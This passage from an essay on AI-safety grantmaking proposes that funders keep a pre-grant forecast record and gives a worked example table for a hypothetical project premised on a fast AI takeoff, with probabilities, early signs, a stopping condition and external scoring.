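The charity evaluator GiveWell reports in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) that it had results for 198 of its 660 forecasts and was often too optimistic about timelines. It also couldn't score some forecasts on time because they were about analyses it hadn't yet done. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) found that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to score. A record therefore has to specify what would count as a result, who will check it and when.

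Here is what the funder of project A might have written before making the grant.

| Entry | Project A |
|---|---|
| Decisive scenario | Fast takeoff: less than a year from AI that can do all AI research without people to AI far beyond the best humans at every cognitive task |
| Probability | Funder 20%; best-informed critic 5% |
| Main evidence | Published forecasts and arguments, plus a private note on why the funder trusts the team |
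| Benefit if takeoff is fast | A one-in-ten chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 10 points, if funded to the end |
| Benefit if takeoff is slow | None |
| Worst plausible result | The methods help developers build more capable AI; expected harm below 0.01 points |
| Early sign of a fast takeoff | An outside evaluator finds within three years that AI has doubled the pace of AI research: 60% likely if takeoff will be fast, 30% if slow |
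| Stopping condition | No other research group uses the methods within three years; 84% likely |
| Named alternative | Project B, which cuts risk by 0.1 points if takeoff is fast and 0.2 if slow |
| When B is better | If fast takeoff has less than an 18% chance, or 15% with the stopping condition |
| Scoring | Someone outside the grant team, after three years and again after ten |

The early sign would raise the funder's probability from 20% to 33% if it appeared and lower it to 12.5% if it didn't. The stopping condition makes A a better bet by putting less money at risk, so the threshold falls from 18% to 15%.

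The record gives a reviewer something specific to check, though it can't show that 20% was reasonable. The critic should supply the 5% personally, so the funder can't choose a weak opponent. The private note lets the reviewer see what the funder knew about the team.

Open Philanthropy worried in 2016 that staff would avoid good grants that were hard to defend in public. A funder can reduce that risk by keeping parts of the record private until the review, and by accepting entries such as "I trust this researcher's judgment" if they come with a probability. Sempere kept most individual evaluations private because a bad review could hurt people who had taken a sensible risk. Funders could publish how accurate their forecasts were across all their grants without naming the researchers whose projects failed.

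The same record would help a funder who prefers to pay for results. If A succeeded, the funder could look up its expected value of 0.20 points and its one-in-fifty chance of success. The funder could then pay for the full 10 points without guessing how the project had looked beforehand. Investors would then have a motive to exaggerate the expected value when they wrote the record, so someone with nothing to gain would have to check it before the work began.
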